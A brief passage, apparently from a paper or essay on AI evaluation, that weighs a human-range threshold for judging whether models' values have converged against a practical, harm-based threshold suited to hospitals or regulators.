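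The human range is therefore the better main threshold for research on whether models' values have converged, with results for contested items reported alongside the overall score. A practical threshold is more useful to a hospital or regulator that can name the harm it wants to prevent and knows how many people rely on each model.
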